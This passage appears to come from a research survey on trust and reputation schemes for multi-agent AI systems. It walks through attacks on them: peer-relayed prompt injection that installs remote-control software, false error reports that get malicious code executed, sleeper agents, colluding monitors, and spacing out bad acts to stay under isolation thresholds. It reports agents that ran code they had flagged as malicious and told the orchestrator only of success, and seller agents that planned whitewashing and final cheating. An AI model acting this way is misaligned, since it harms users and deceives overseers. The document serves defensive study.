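The beta score estimates how often a peer behaves badly, but not how much damage each bad act does. Suppose B correctly handles 99 payments of $10 and then diverts one of $50,000, about 50 times the total it handled honestly. B's score falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, even if the theft counts as ten bad acts.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar scheme on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

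Their model can weight an outcome by the value of the transaction. If a $50,000 payment has a weight of 1, a $10 payment has a weight of 0.0002, and B's 99 small payments raise its score only from 0.5 to 0.505. A would then have little reason to trust B with the large payment. This works only if someone can value the act in advance, which is hard when an agent asks to read a confidential database.

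An agent's record in one kind of work may also be weak evidence of its reliability in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines keeping a separate trust score for each skill and how much one score should influence another. Using scores from other skills helps when an agent has little history in a skill, but an attacker can earn trust in one skill and exploit it in another. The proposed defences limit what an attacker can gain with a given budget but do not eliminate the gain.

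### Trust passed on through recommendations

The scores so far require someone to have dealt with the peer. If A has never worked with C, it may rely on B's opinion of C. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) turns this idea into a calculation for file-sharing networks, where malicious users upload fake files. The method assumes that a peer that shares genuine files will usually rate others truthfully too.

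Each peer *i* subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides by the total over all peers, which gives *c*(*i*,*j*), the share of its trust that *i* places in *j*. To find how far to trust a third peer *k*, it weights each acquaintance's opinion by its trust in that acquaintance:

*t*(*i*,*k*) = Σ *c*(*i*,*j*) × *c*(*j*,*k*), summed over all *j*

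Suppose A places 0.8 of its trust in B and 0.2 in another agent, X. B places 0.5 of its trust in C, and X places 0.1. A's trust in C is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Repeating this calculation brings in the opinions of B's and X's own acquaintances. The algorithm ensures the conditions under which every peer ends up with the same list of global scores. This list is an eigenvector of the table of ratings, which gives the algorithm its name.

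Now suppose B is compromised and places all its trust in M, an agent the attacker controls. A's trust in M jumps from 0 to 0.8, although they have never interacted, and A's trust in C falls to 0.02. As long as B's own work stays good, A has no reason to lower its rating of B.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated "malicious spies", peers that served only authentic files but recommended partners that served fake ones. The spies' own uploads therefore never exposed them. For about 500 authentic uploads, the spies and their partners achieved around 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when malicious peers mixed real and fake files themselves. EigenTrust still did better than choosing sources at random in every mix of spies and partners tested.

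A group of attackers could also rate only one another and so trap trust inside the group. EigenTrust counters this by naming a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and returning a fixed share *a* of all trust to them at each step:

new scores = (1 − *a*) × (scores passed on through ratings) + *a* × (shares of the pre-trusted peers)

In a simulation where 40% of the peers were malicious and worked together, EigenTrust reduced the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Some of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes, because the simulation assumed that honest users shared bad files 5% of the time.

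Because the pre-trusted peers' share is fixed, other peers' ratings cannot remove it. Suppose *a* = 0.1 and a network of 1,000 peers has three pre-trusted peers with equal shares. Each always holds at least 3.3% of all trust, while the average peer holds 0.1%. If one is compromised, it can give M at least 3%, or 30 times the average, until someone removes it from the pre-trusted list. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted peer should belong to a malicious group, and they suggest choosing very few. An orchestrator whose claims all other agents accept is in much the same position as a pre-trusted peer.

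Rare, severe acts are a problem here too. Kamvar and colleagues state that EigenTrust does not address a peer that answers every hundredth request with a virus and the rest with the correct file.

### Peers that alternate between good and bad

In an on-off attack, a peer behaves well to build trust and then misuses it. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, uses the notation *n*G-*m*B for a repeating pattern of *n* good acts and *m* bad ones. The cycle above of one good task and two bad ones is a 1G-2B attack.

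Much of this work concerns wireless networks, where devices rely on one another and an attacker may capture one that the others already trust. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) simulated attacks on trust scores in such a network and defences against them. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes counting a node's past misbehaviour against it when calculating its trust value, so that later good behaviour does not simply erase that history.

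*Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks* describes another defence, used in networks of cooperating intrusion detectors. Nodes gain reputation slowly through good conduct and lose it after a few bad acts. They send one another test requests at random times, which should be hard to distinguish from normal messages, to get fresh evidence about a trusted node without waiting for it to do harm. But the method assumes that a malicious node answers everyone untruthfully, and one that cheats only selected peers could still look honest to the rest.

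It is difficult to let a peer earn its trust back safely. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) identifies weaknesses in existing schemes for this and presents one designed to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks. Simulations of a sensor network showed its advantages. But any score calculated only from outcomes will be the same for two peers with identical records, even if one had a brief fault and the other is an attacker temporarily behaving well. To tell them apart, the system needs other evidence, such as proof that someone has replaced the compromised agent's software and cleared its memory.

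### Coming back under a new name

A peer with a low trust score can sometimes escape it by registering again under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. In the beta model, an agent isolated at a score of 0.29 returns at 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.3.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed a repeated game in which the system pairs players at random each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Between rounds, anyone may take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept that established players will sometimes cheat them, because a cheat who takes a new name then loses more as a newcomer than they gained by cheating.

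These dues apply to honest newcomers too. If a fraction *α* of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − *α* / (2 − *α*), or about 0.95 when *α* = 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better.

A beta score can put newcomers at a similar disadvantage by starting them at Beta(1,9), which gives a score of 0.1. A newcomer then needs 20 good tasks to reach 0.7, as does an honest agent that returns under a new name after a repair.

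Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee for new names, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. They prefer an intermediary that certifies only one name per person in each community, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Among agents, such a limit would have to apply to operators, because one operator can run thousands of agents. The survey on data sharing likewise describes linking identities to a unique real-world identifier as the most effective way to make fake ones harder to create.

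Without such a limit, an attacker can also use many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. EigenTrust sends 10% of requests to peers with no trust to give newcomers a chance, and an attacker with thousands of new names could receive nearly all of those requests. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can prevent attackers from benefiting from Sybil attacks. A symmetric function singles out no peer in advance, so EigenTrust is not symmetric because it singles out its founders.

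Sybil ratings already affect real agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for publishing agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, and recalculated the scores without suspected Sybil ratings. On Ethereum, this lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that had both suspected Sybil ratings and others. The inflation was concentrated among agents that offered services, the ones other parties are most likely to choose.

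*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes fake ratings expensive by basing each rating on payments that connect a provider to peers the buyer already trusts. The study used 66 million agent transactions and simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating those ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similar buyers. This makes inventing a peer more expensive, but an attacker who takes over a peer the buyer already trusts gets that peer's payment history without having to make the payments.

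The opposite case, an old name with new software behind it, gets less attention. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that EigenTrust and similar methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code or agents that change over time. If B has a score of 0.99 on Monday and its operator replaces its model overnight, it still has 0.99 on Tuesday. Resetting the score at every update would prevent this, but B would then have to earn trust again as a newcomer after each security patch.

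## Experiments on whether agents obey a compromised peer

A trust score protects an agent only if something acts on it. If a system keeps no score, the agent's language model receives a peer's request as text and either acts on it or refuses. In the supplier example, experiments can measure how often an agent in C's position changes the bank details when a compromised B asks it to.

Researchers can make B malicious from its first message, or have it do honest work for a while before it becomes malicious. In the first design, C has no record of B to rely on, so the experiment measures how C treats any peer in its system. Researchers need to compare the two designs to see what earned trust adds.

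### One harmful command, three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) built agents that could run commands on a computer and tried to make them install a program that would give an attacker control of the machine. In the direct test, the command to install it arrived in the user's message. In the document test, the command was hidden in a file the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the peer test, one agent read the poisoned file and passed the command to a second agent, which had been told in its instructions that other agents would call on it and that it should work "efficiently and securely". The peer had no history with the second agent, so this test uses the first design.

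The paper exists in two versions with very different figures:

| Route | First version: models that obeyed | Revised version: models that obeyed at least once | Revised version: share of all attempts that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | 7 of 17 | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Peer | 14 of 17 | 18 of 18 | Just over 80% |

The last column is a count from the detailed results for each model. The first version is also inconsistent about whether Llama 3 8B obeyed the direct command, so that version's count for that route could be 6.

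Much of the increase between versions comes from a change in the test. The first version reports one outcome per model and route. For the revised version, the researchers tried six malicious prompts per route, combining two messages with three forms of the command, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. A model with an independent 40% chance of obeying each prompt would have a 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%, chance of obeying at least one of the six. The figure of 18 out of 18 therefore means that every model obeyed at least one of the six prompts sent through a peer, though it may have refused others.

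The gap between the direct and peer routes also comes almost entirely from four models: Llama 4, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they obeyed 6 of 24 direct commands and 18 of 24 from a peer. The other 14 models obeyed between 80% and 90% of the commands on both routes. Picking out the four models after seeing the results exaggerates their gap somewhat, since a low direct score can be partly luck. Still, Llama 4 refused all six commands from the user and all six from documents, but carried out four from a peer.

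The user may not notice the attack, because with the most effective combination of message and command, every model in the peer test ran the harmful program and also completed the user's ordinary task.

### Honest agents that pass on hostile text

An agent can pass on an attack without being malicious itself. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) assumed that every agent was benign and put the attack into web pages and files. They tested three multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with up to four models from OpenAI and Google: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

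In their attack, a user asks the system to open a page that contains a false error report. The agent that reads the page passes the report on, the orchestrator treats it as genuine, and another agent then runs the attacker's code. The orchestrator relies on inherited trust here, because it assumes its subagents report the state of their work correctly.

The main attack through web pages succeeded on average in 45% to 64% of trials across the frameworks and orchestrators tested, although the rates for individual models in the same results average 49% to 77%. Previously known prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, which carried out none of the direct requests to run malicious code and explicitly refused 72% of them. When the request arrived as a false error report, GPT-4o systems ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials.

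One agent's caution often failed to protect the system. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself and warned in a comment against executing it, but a third agent executed it.

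Checking whether B's software is intact would not reveal the attack to an operator, because B is running the right program and reporting what it read. C, or the orchestrator, also has to distinguish B's own statements from text that B is passing on.

### Trust in the peer, or willingness to obey anyone

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents. Their experiment can't establish this because more than the source of the command changed. The direct prompts contained urgent or manipulative language, such as an order to ignore prior knowledge, while the peer sent only the command. In the first version, the direct test also included an instruction to judge whether the text was malicious before acting on it. A model may have refused the direct prompt because its wording looked suspicious or because the model had been told to check for malicious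 text.

In 11 of the 80 direct attacks that succeeded in the revised version, the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. The researchers suggest that these agents act as though having a tool means they are allowed to use it.

The ranking of the attack routes also depends on the tool. In a further test on three models, the agents' only tool was for checking whether another computer was reachable. The direct and document attacks still succeeded, because the models passed extra commands to the tool along with the computer's address. The peer attack failed, because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. With a file-search tool that could also launch programs, the peer attack worked on all three models again. Switching tools changed what the agent could do for its peer, but is very unlikely to have changed how much it trusted that peer.

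Triedman and colleagues' useful baselines included harmless pages and direct requests for malicious code. But a false error report is worded differently from a direct request, and it makes running the code look like a step towards finishing the user's task. GPT-4o's behaviour could therefore reflect trust in the reporting agent, or just an effort to get past an apparent obstacle.

A cleaner experiment would keep the request, the tools and the instructions identical and change only the sender and the history. Four conditions would separate the main explanations. The rates in this table are invented to show the calculation:

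| Sender of the harmful request | What happened before | C obeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown outsider | Nothing | 60% |
| B, a peer in the same system | Nothing | 70% |
| B, a peer in the same system | Twenty honest tasks from another peer, X | 74% |
| B, a peer in the same system | Twenty honest tasks from B | 87% |

With these figures, C would obey an outsider 60% of the time simply because it tends to follow instructions. B's membership of the system would add 10 points. A long run of uneventful work would add 4 more, whoever sent it, perhaps because C had got used to complying. Only the last 13 points would be trust that B had earned. Without the third row, an experimenter would attribute 17 points to B's record instead of 13.

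The remedy depends on what accounts for most of C's obedience. If C obeys outsiders almost as often as peers, lowering B's trust score will do little, and C needs narrower permissions or better resistance to harmful requests in general. If C obeys mostly because of B's record, resetting that record after a suspected compromise should help.

### Telling an agent whom to trust

Inherited trust often reaches an agent as a sentence in its prompt, for example a statement from the orchestrator that B is reliable. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such statements in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and recorded how often it disclosed more than the task required. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 invented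 scenes, which included office work, deep-sea archaeology and a colony on Mars.

Disclosure rose with trust in all four model families. These are the average rates in AgentScope, one of the three frameworks they used:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

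Low stated trust did not always give much protection. In AutoGen, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 38% of conversations at the lowest trust setting and 56% at the highest.

The method may account for part of the result. The trust setting changed how the agent regarded the other agent, how strictly it refused requests, and how much detail it gave. An agent set to be less strict will probably disclose more even if it ignores the statement about trust. Varying only that statement would show how much it contributes.

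The strict scoring rule also counts any sensitive disclosure as excessive, even if it might be sensible. In one scene, a warehouse is on fire and a trusted employee asks for the entry code to save the gold inside, and giving the code counts as a leak.

Most of the requesting agents weren't attackers. Xu and colleagues found that unexpected or urgent requests led to excessive disclosure 41% of the time, compared with 20% for openly malicious ones such as impersonation. A compromised peer would therefore get more from a plausible emergency request than from an obvious attack. Splitting each secret among several agents reduced Llama's disclosure at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) instead proposes a controller that adjusts agents' capabilities according to trust.

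If labels have a substantial effect, an operator who revokes B's token also has to remove any sentence in C's prompt that calls B reliable.

### A peer that fails after honest work

In the three experiments above, trust came from a peer's position or from a label. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), agents formed their own view of a teammate over a series of games. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew one part. In every round, an agent could pay a coin to check another part, propose a complete password, or pass. A wrong proposal eliminated the agent that made it, but if nobody made a proposal, the game eliminated an agent at random, so agents could not safely keep checking forever.

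Three of the agents ran the model under test, while a script controlled the fourth. Chen measured trust by the number of checks and compared it with the number the same model made without memory of earlier games. With a scripted teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its checks per game from 4.9 to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Most of the reduction was in checks on the other teammates, so it reflects confidence in the whole team as much as in the scripted agent.

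In the schedule closest to a compromised peer, the scripted agent gave right answers for three games, wrong ones for two, and then right ones again. Opus made 2.5 checks per game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.9, up from 1.3 and 2.2 with a reliable teammate. Without memory, the same models made 4.9 and 5.3. This suggests that a peer with a good record keeps some of the trust it earned after it fails, but how much is uncertain because Chen's averages cover every game in which the scripted agent was right, including the three before it failed.

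Chen also tested a teammate that failed twice near the start, which provides the comparison the second design needs. These are the shares of all checks that the agents aimed at the culprit in games 9 to 11:

| Model | Two failures near the start | Two failures after three good games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 43% |

The culprit's early good record seems to have protected it from Opus's suspicion. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained more suspicious when the failures followed an established good record, which Chen interprets as a lasting reaction to the violation. But those failures were also more recent by game 9, which could explain the suspicion on its own. Recency would, if anything, have made Opus more suspicious too, so its result is stronger evidence that a good record can protect a peer. Each schedule had only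 ten runs per model.

The spacing of the failures mattered too. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row near the start, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An attacker who controls a trusted peer could exploit this by doing plenty of honest work between bad acts, much like the on-off attacks on trust scores.

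Of these four experiments, only Chen's uses a peer that works honestly before it turns bad. It still doesn't answer the supplier question, because the scripted agent made mistakes and never asked anyone to do something harmful. C has to decide whether to carry out an instruction, whereas the agents in Chen's experiment had to decide whether to check an answer. Tests of DynaTrust also include sleeper agents, but they measure how well a defence isolates those agents.

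### Whether newer models resist better

The revised version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* suggests that newer models have improved more at refusing commands from users than from peers. Llama 3.3 obeyed all six commands when given them directly and five when given them through a peer, while Llama 4 obeyed none directly and four through a peer. Gemini 2.0 Flash obeyed all six either way, while Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed three directly and five through a peer. This may be because safety training concentrates on requests from people, as Lupinacci and colleagues propose. However, the models also differ in size and purpose, and six prompts are too few to measure small changes.

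Chen's models are newer, but the experiment did not test resistance to attack. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced their checks by about 60% to 85% when a teammate proved reliable. The two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed much less. If more capable models behave this way in real work, they may at first check a newly compromised peer less than smaller models would. They would also do more useful work while the peer was honest. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making almost six checks a game and lost in every scenario with failures, nearly always because its agents delayed too long.

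Gemini 2.5 Flash also appears in both studies. In the game, it kept checking a teammate that had never been wrong, but in the other experiment it carried out five of the six harmful commands that came through a peer. The two tests may have used different releases of the model, but the contrast suggests that distrusting a peer's answers and refusing its instructions are separate behaviors, so a good result on one should not be counted as a good result on the other.

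These results therefore do not settle whether the models of 2026 obey malicious peers less often. Repeating the peer test on them would be informative only if it separated the effect of the sender from the effect of the wording, since a newer model might simply have learned to recognise the old prompts.

### Notes that outlast the peer

All of these harmful requests took effect within one session, not through notes that C reads after B has gone. Xu and colleagues cleared all history between conversations and gave their agents no shared memory, so they could not detect delayed effects.

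Research on poisoned memory shows that such effects are possible. Besides MINJA, which attacks through ordinary queries, Chu cites work in which entries inserted into an agent's memory redirected its actions in later tasks. The number of papers in Chu's survey on memory attacks that span sessions rose from three to six when the search was extended to April 2026. Inserted entries are only part of the problem with a compromised peer, because much of what B wrote may be true and useful, and C has to decide what to do with all of it after learning of the compromise.

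Chen provides some evidence on a related case, in which the notes describe a peer. The agents carried forward a summary of earlier games, and the no-memory version used the same prompt without that summary. Removing the summary therefore removed the trust, and Opus went back to 4.9 checks per game. After a compromise, an operator could likewise delete C's notes about B. But this would also erase any record of B's failures, so C would treat B as an unknown peer instead of one with a bad history.

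An experiment could test how C uses notes that B wrote. B stores 20 entries for C, 19 correct and one containing the false account number. The researchers then remove B and give C a task that needs several of the entries. In one condition C learns nothing about B, in another it learns that B was compromised before writing the false entry, and in a third it gets the same warning but the entries no longer show who wrote them. The researchers would count how often C uses the false entry and how many correct ones it discards. If the warning helps only when the entries carry B's name, revoking trust requires a record of who wrote each note. If C uses the false entry despite the warning and the name, someone has to remove or quarantine the notes before C reads them.

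## Experiments on detecting and isolating a peer that turns

Since models often carry out harmful requests from a peer, some defences take the decision to comply away from the agent receiving the request. They screen messages in transit, keep a record of each sender and cut off a sender whose record gets too bad. Tests of these defences measure how many attacks they stop, how long a malicious agent stays connected and how much ordinary work they disrupt.

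### How DynaTrust judges a message and its sender

In DynaTrust, the defence against sleeper agents, when B sends an instruction to C, a small language model called the fast auditor checks it before C receives it. If the auditor rates the instruction harmless with high confidence, the system forwards it. Otherwise the system sends it to a jury of other agents, chosen for their expertise in the task and their high trust scores.

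Each juror reports a risk and its confidence in that judgement, both between 0 and 1. A risk above a strict threshold, such as 0.85, counts as a vote to block. The system multiplies each juror's trust score *T* by its confidence *q* to get the weight of its vote:

risk of the instruction = (sum of *Tq* for jurors who vote to block) / (sum of *Tq* for all jurors)

The verdict also changes B's trust score, which is a beta score with a heavier penalty for bad acts. A safe verdict adds *ω* to *α*, and an unsafe one adds *ωΨ* to *β*, where *Ψ* is much greater than 1. *ω* is larger for critical tasks such as writing code.

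If B's score falls below 0.3, the system removes all of B's communication links and replaces it with an agent that has the same role and capabilities but not B's memory. This stops B's messages within the system, but someone still has to revoke any credentials B holds for outside tools.

### The price of isolating an agent at once

The experiments in *DynaTrust* used four multi-agent frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) and five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some of the coding agents were sleepers. The ordinary tasks came from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises with automatic tests, and the triggers from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers mixed ordinary tasks and triggers five to one.

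| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

In 600 requests with this mix, 500 are ordinary tasks and 100 are attacks. Compared with DynaTrust, immediate isolation blocks 2.4 more attacks on average and completes 92 fewer tasks, or about 38 fewer tasks for each extra attack blocked. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if one attack can empty a bank account. If attacks were ten times rarer and the blocking and completion rates stayed the same, immediate isolation would complete about 380 fewer tasks for each extra attack blocked.

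Isolation speed may not explain the whole loss. If the comparison system did not replace the agents it isolated, some tasks may have failed because no agent was left to do them. A fairer test would give both systems the same replacements and vary only how quickly they isolate an agent.

A competing defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks on average, so DynaTrust's lead is 43.7 percentage points, or about 90% in relative terms. Neither figure matches the 41.7% improvement reported in the paper's abstract, but the discrepancy is small compared with the lead.

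*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that appears to have earlier been called AgentShield. It audits the 30% of agents best placed to spread an error. Three small models check each audited output, and unless all three pass it, a panel of stronger models votes. In the developers' tests, attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on average, and the defence restored 19.8 points, or 92.5% of the loss. That figure measures recovered accuracy, not blocked requests, so it doesn't contradict the 48.7%. But AgentShield did much worse in a rival's test than in its developers' tests, and DynaTrust's 92.4% also comes from its own developers.

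*DynaTrust* also tests the system with parts removed. Without the trust update, the system blocked about 80% of attacks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, and wrongly flagged about 6.6% of ordinary tasks. Keeping a record of each agent therefore added about 12 points of protection and removed about two thirds of the false alarms, while most of the blocking came from judging individual messages. It is less clear why judging messages worked so well, since the jury alone blocked about 41% of attacks and the auditor alone about 7%. An auditor that only decides which messages reach the jury cannot make the jury block more of them, so the versions must have differed in some other way.

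The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise, because a harmful request from AdvBench stands out among programming exercises. A false bank account number would be harder to detect, since it looks just like an honest correction to a supplier's record. The researchers knew which messages were attacks because they had set the triggers. In normal operation, DynaTrust relies only on its own classifications, and an attack misclassified as safe raises the attacker's trust score.

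### A sleeper agent over 100 turns

The 100-turn case study in *DynaTrust* included 20 attacks. The sleeper's trust score dropped sharply at some of them, such as those at turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered during honest work in between. At turn 69 the score reached 0.226, and the system isolated the agent. No single attack made trust collapse rapidly in this case, although the paper says elsewhere that one malicious act can do so if the verdict is confident enough. *DynaTrust* presents the delay as deliberate, because the same tolerance protects an honest agent that makes an occasional mistake.

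Even if the system recognises every attack, an agent that attacks on one turn in five can stay above the 0.3 threshold indefinitely unless each attack counts more than about 9.3 times as much as a good act. This follows from the earlier formula for how much bad behaviour a threshold permits.

The attacker stayed connected for 62 turns after the attack at turn 7, but the system was still screening its messages. At most 19 of the 20 attacks came before isolation, because one came at turn 89. If each had the average 7.6% chance of getting through, about 1.4 would succeed. If screening blocked only 80%, as it did without the trust update, 3.8 would succeed. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm one success can do. A single false account number may be enough to divert a payment, whereas a later test may catch a faulty function.

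C also keeps whatever B told it during the first 68 turns, including anything harmful that passed the screen.

### How soon to trust the replacement

The replacement had a score of about 0.95 within three turns. An agent that starts at 0.5 in the ordinary beta model needs 18 good tasks to reach that level. DynaTrust starts every agent at 1.0, so the replacement's high score comes more from the starting value than from its three turns of work.

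Whether that starting value is reasonable depends on why B turned. If the cause was text in B's memory, a new instance without that memory doesn't have the problem, and making it earn trust slowly would mostly delay useful work. But it could be compromised too if it reads the same poisoned document. If the cause was a trigger in the model's weights or a changed tool, a replacement with the same model and tools has the same flaw, yet it starts with nearly full trust.

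The experiment could not detect this second kind of failure. The researchers designated certain agents as malicious, so a new agent without that designation was necessarily clean. The new agent blocked the attack at turn 89, but that does not show that restarting an agent that had actually been compromised would repair it.

An operator who doesn't know the cause could restrict the replacement at first, as ACCA allows after a relevant change. In the supplier system, the replacement might read records and draft changes while another agent or a person approves each write.

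More caution makes sense when an outside provider supplies the new instance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) placed language-model sellers in a simulated market where reputation was the only protection. Probes of the sellers' reasoning showed that they intended to re-enter under a new identity (whitewashing) in 63.4% of cases. Every seller planned to cheat at the end, when it had no future sales to lose. These were plans, not completed frauds, and sellers in a marketplace have different incentives from agents in one company. Even so, a high starting score would make whitewashing easy.

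### When some of the jurors are compromised

*DynaTrust* acknowledges that its jury works only if most of the selected experts are honest. Selecting by expertise makes an honest majority harder to guarantee, because a system may have only a few agents that understand, for example, payments, and an attacker needs to control only those.

The weights can also give a dishonest juror too much influence. Suppose three jurors all have trust scores of 0.9. Two honest jurors vote to block an instruction with a confidence of 0.5, so each vote has a weight of 0.45. The third, a sleeper, votes to pass it and claims a confidence of 1, so its vote has a weight of 0.9. The risk is then 0.9/1.8, or 0.5, because the sleeper's vote weighs as much as the two honest votes combined. The trust score doesn't prevent this, since a sleeper that has not yet acted has a good record.

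Wang and colleagues choose their three small auditors at random and assume that fewer than a third of the pool is malicious. The chance that all three are malicious is then below 1/27, or about 4%. One honest auditor that notices a problem is enough to send the output to the larger panel. This caution also causes false alarms, and the small auditors alone flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of harmless outputs, depending on the network. The panel reduced this to between 1.9% and 3.1%.

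Their tests also show that a compromised monitor can be worse than none. With agents connected in a chain, an attack reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 67.9%, and adding a single judge that colluded with the attacker reduced it further, to 51.5%. The full defence restored it to 90.6%. However, the one-third limit covers only auditors that an attacker controls. Honest auditors running on the same model may all miss the same well-disguised attack, and random selection does little to prevent that.

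### Reading trust from a model's attention

A-Trust uses a language model's attention weights, rather than a jury, to judge whether a message is trustworthy. These weights determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. The model computes many sets of weights in parallel, in components called heads. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, found that untrustworthy messages produce different attention patterns from harmless ones.

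The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages. Some were harmless, and each of the others had exactly one of six faults: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They passed each message through Llama 3.1 8B and, for each of the model's 32 heads, averaged the attention given to the message across all layers. They then trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault on those 32 numbers. The system discards a message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold.

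Across four kinds of attack, four sets of tasks and three network layouts, A-Trust detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages detected only 50% to 68%. A-Trust also flagged about 7% to 10% of messages on tasks that the agents solved correctly. It took an average of 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for the rating method. A-Trust requires access to a model's attention weights, but the agents can run on a different model. Llama's attention also worked for judging messages from agents running on GPT-4o.

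He and colleagues then increased the number of compromised agents in a fully connected group of four. These are the results on physics questions, where the refusal attack rewrites messages so that the group declines to answer:

| Compromised agents | Malicious messages detected, by type of attack | Refusal attack succeeds without A-Trust | Refusal attack succeeds with A-Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
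| 1 | 80.5% to 87.7% | 94.6% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 78.3% to 86.2% | 96.3% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 75.5% to 83.8% | 97.2% | 28.4% |

A-Trust got only slightly worse when three of the four agents were compromised, because it uses a separate model to judge messages. A vote among the agents would be worthless in that case. Flagged messages on correctly solved tasks rose from 9.6% to 14.8%. A-Trust also helped less against attacks meant to cause wrong answers. With one agent compromised, an attack that inserted errors into that agent's messages raised the group's error rate to 74.5%. A-Trust lowered this to 49.1%, compared with 42.6% with A-Trust running and no attack.

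A-Trust also keeps a record of each agent and removes one if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker and no honest agent. It would be much less effective against an agent that attacks only occasionally. If A-Trust flags 85% of malicious messages and 9% of harmless ones, an agent that attacks in one message out of five, like DynaTrust's sleeper, would have about 24% of its messages flagged. An agent that attacks half the time would have about 47% flagged, which is still below the 80% threshold.

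He and colleagues argue that their records would expose an agent that first earns trust and then turns, but they did not test this. Their classifiers have the most trouble with false statements. At the chosen threshold, the classifier for factual errors wrongly flagged 33% of harmless messages in the training collection, so in uncertain cases the system has another model check the claim with a web search. A message giving a false bank account number could be relevant, clear and well written, and a web search is unlikely to reveal the supplier's real one.

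### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The usual benchmarks use attacks chosen before the defence is in place, but a real attacker may know the defence and try to avoid it. Several studies from 2026 test defences against such attackers, with mixed results.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, examined detectors that convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and look for outliers. They compared an obvious attacker with attackers whose messages stayed close to ordinary discussion. The agents answered multiple-choice questions and then voted, and these are their accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B:

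| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Disguised attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 39.6% |
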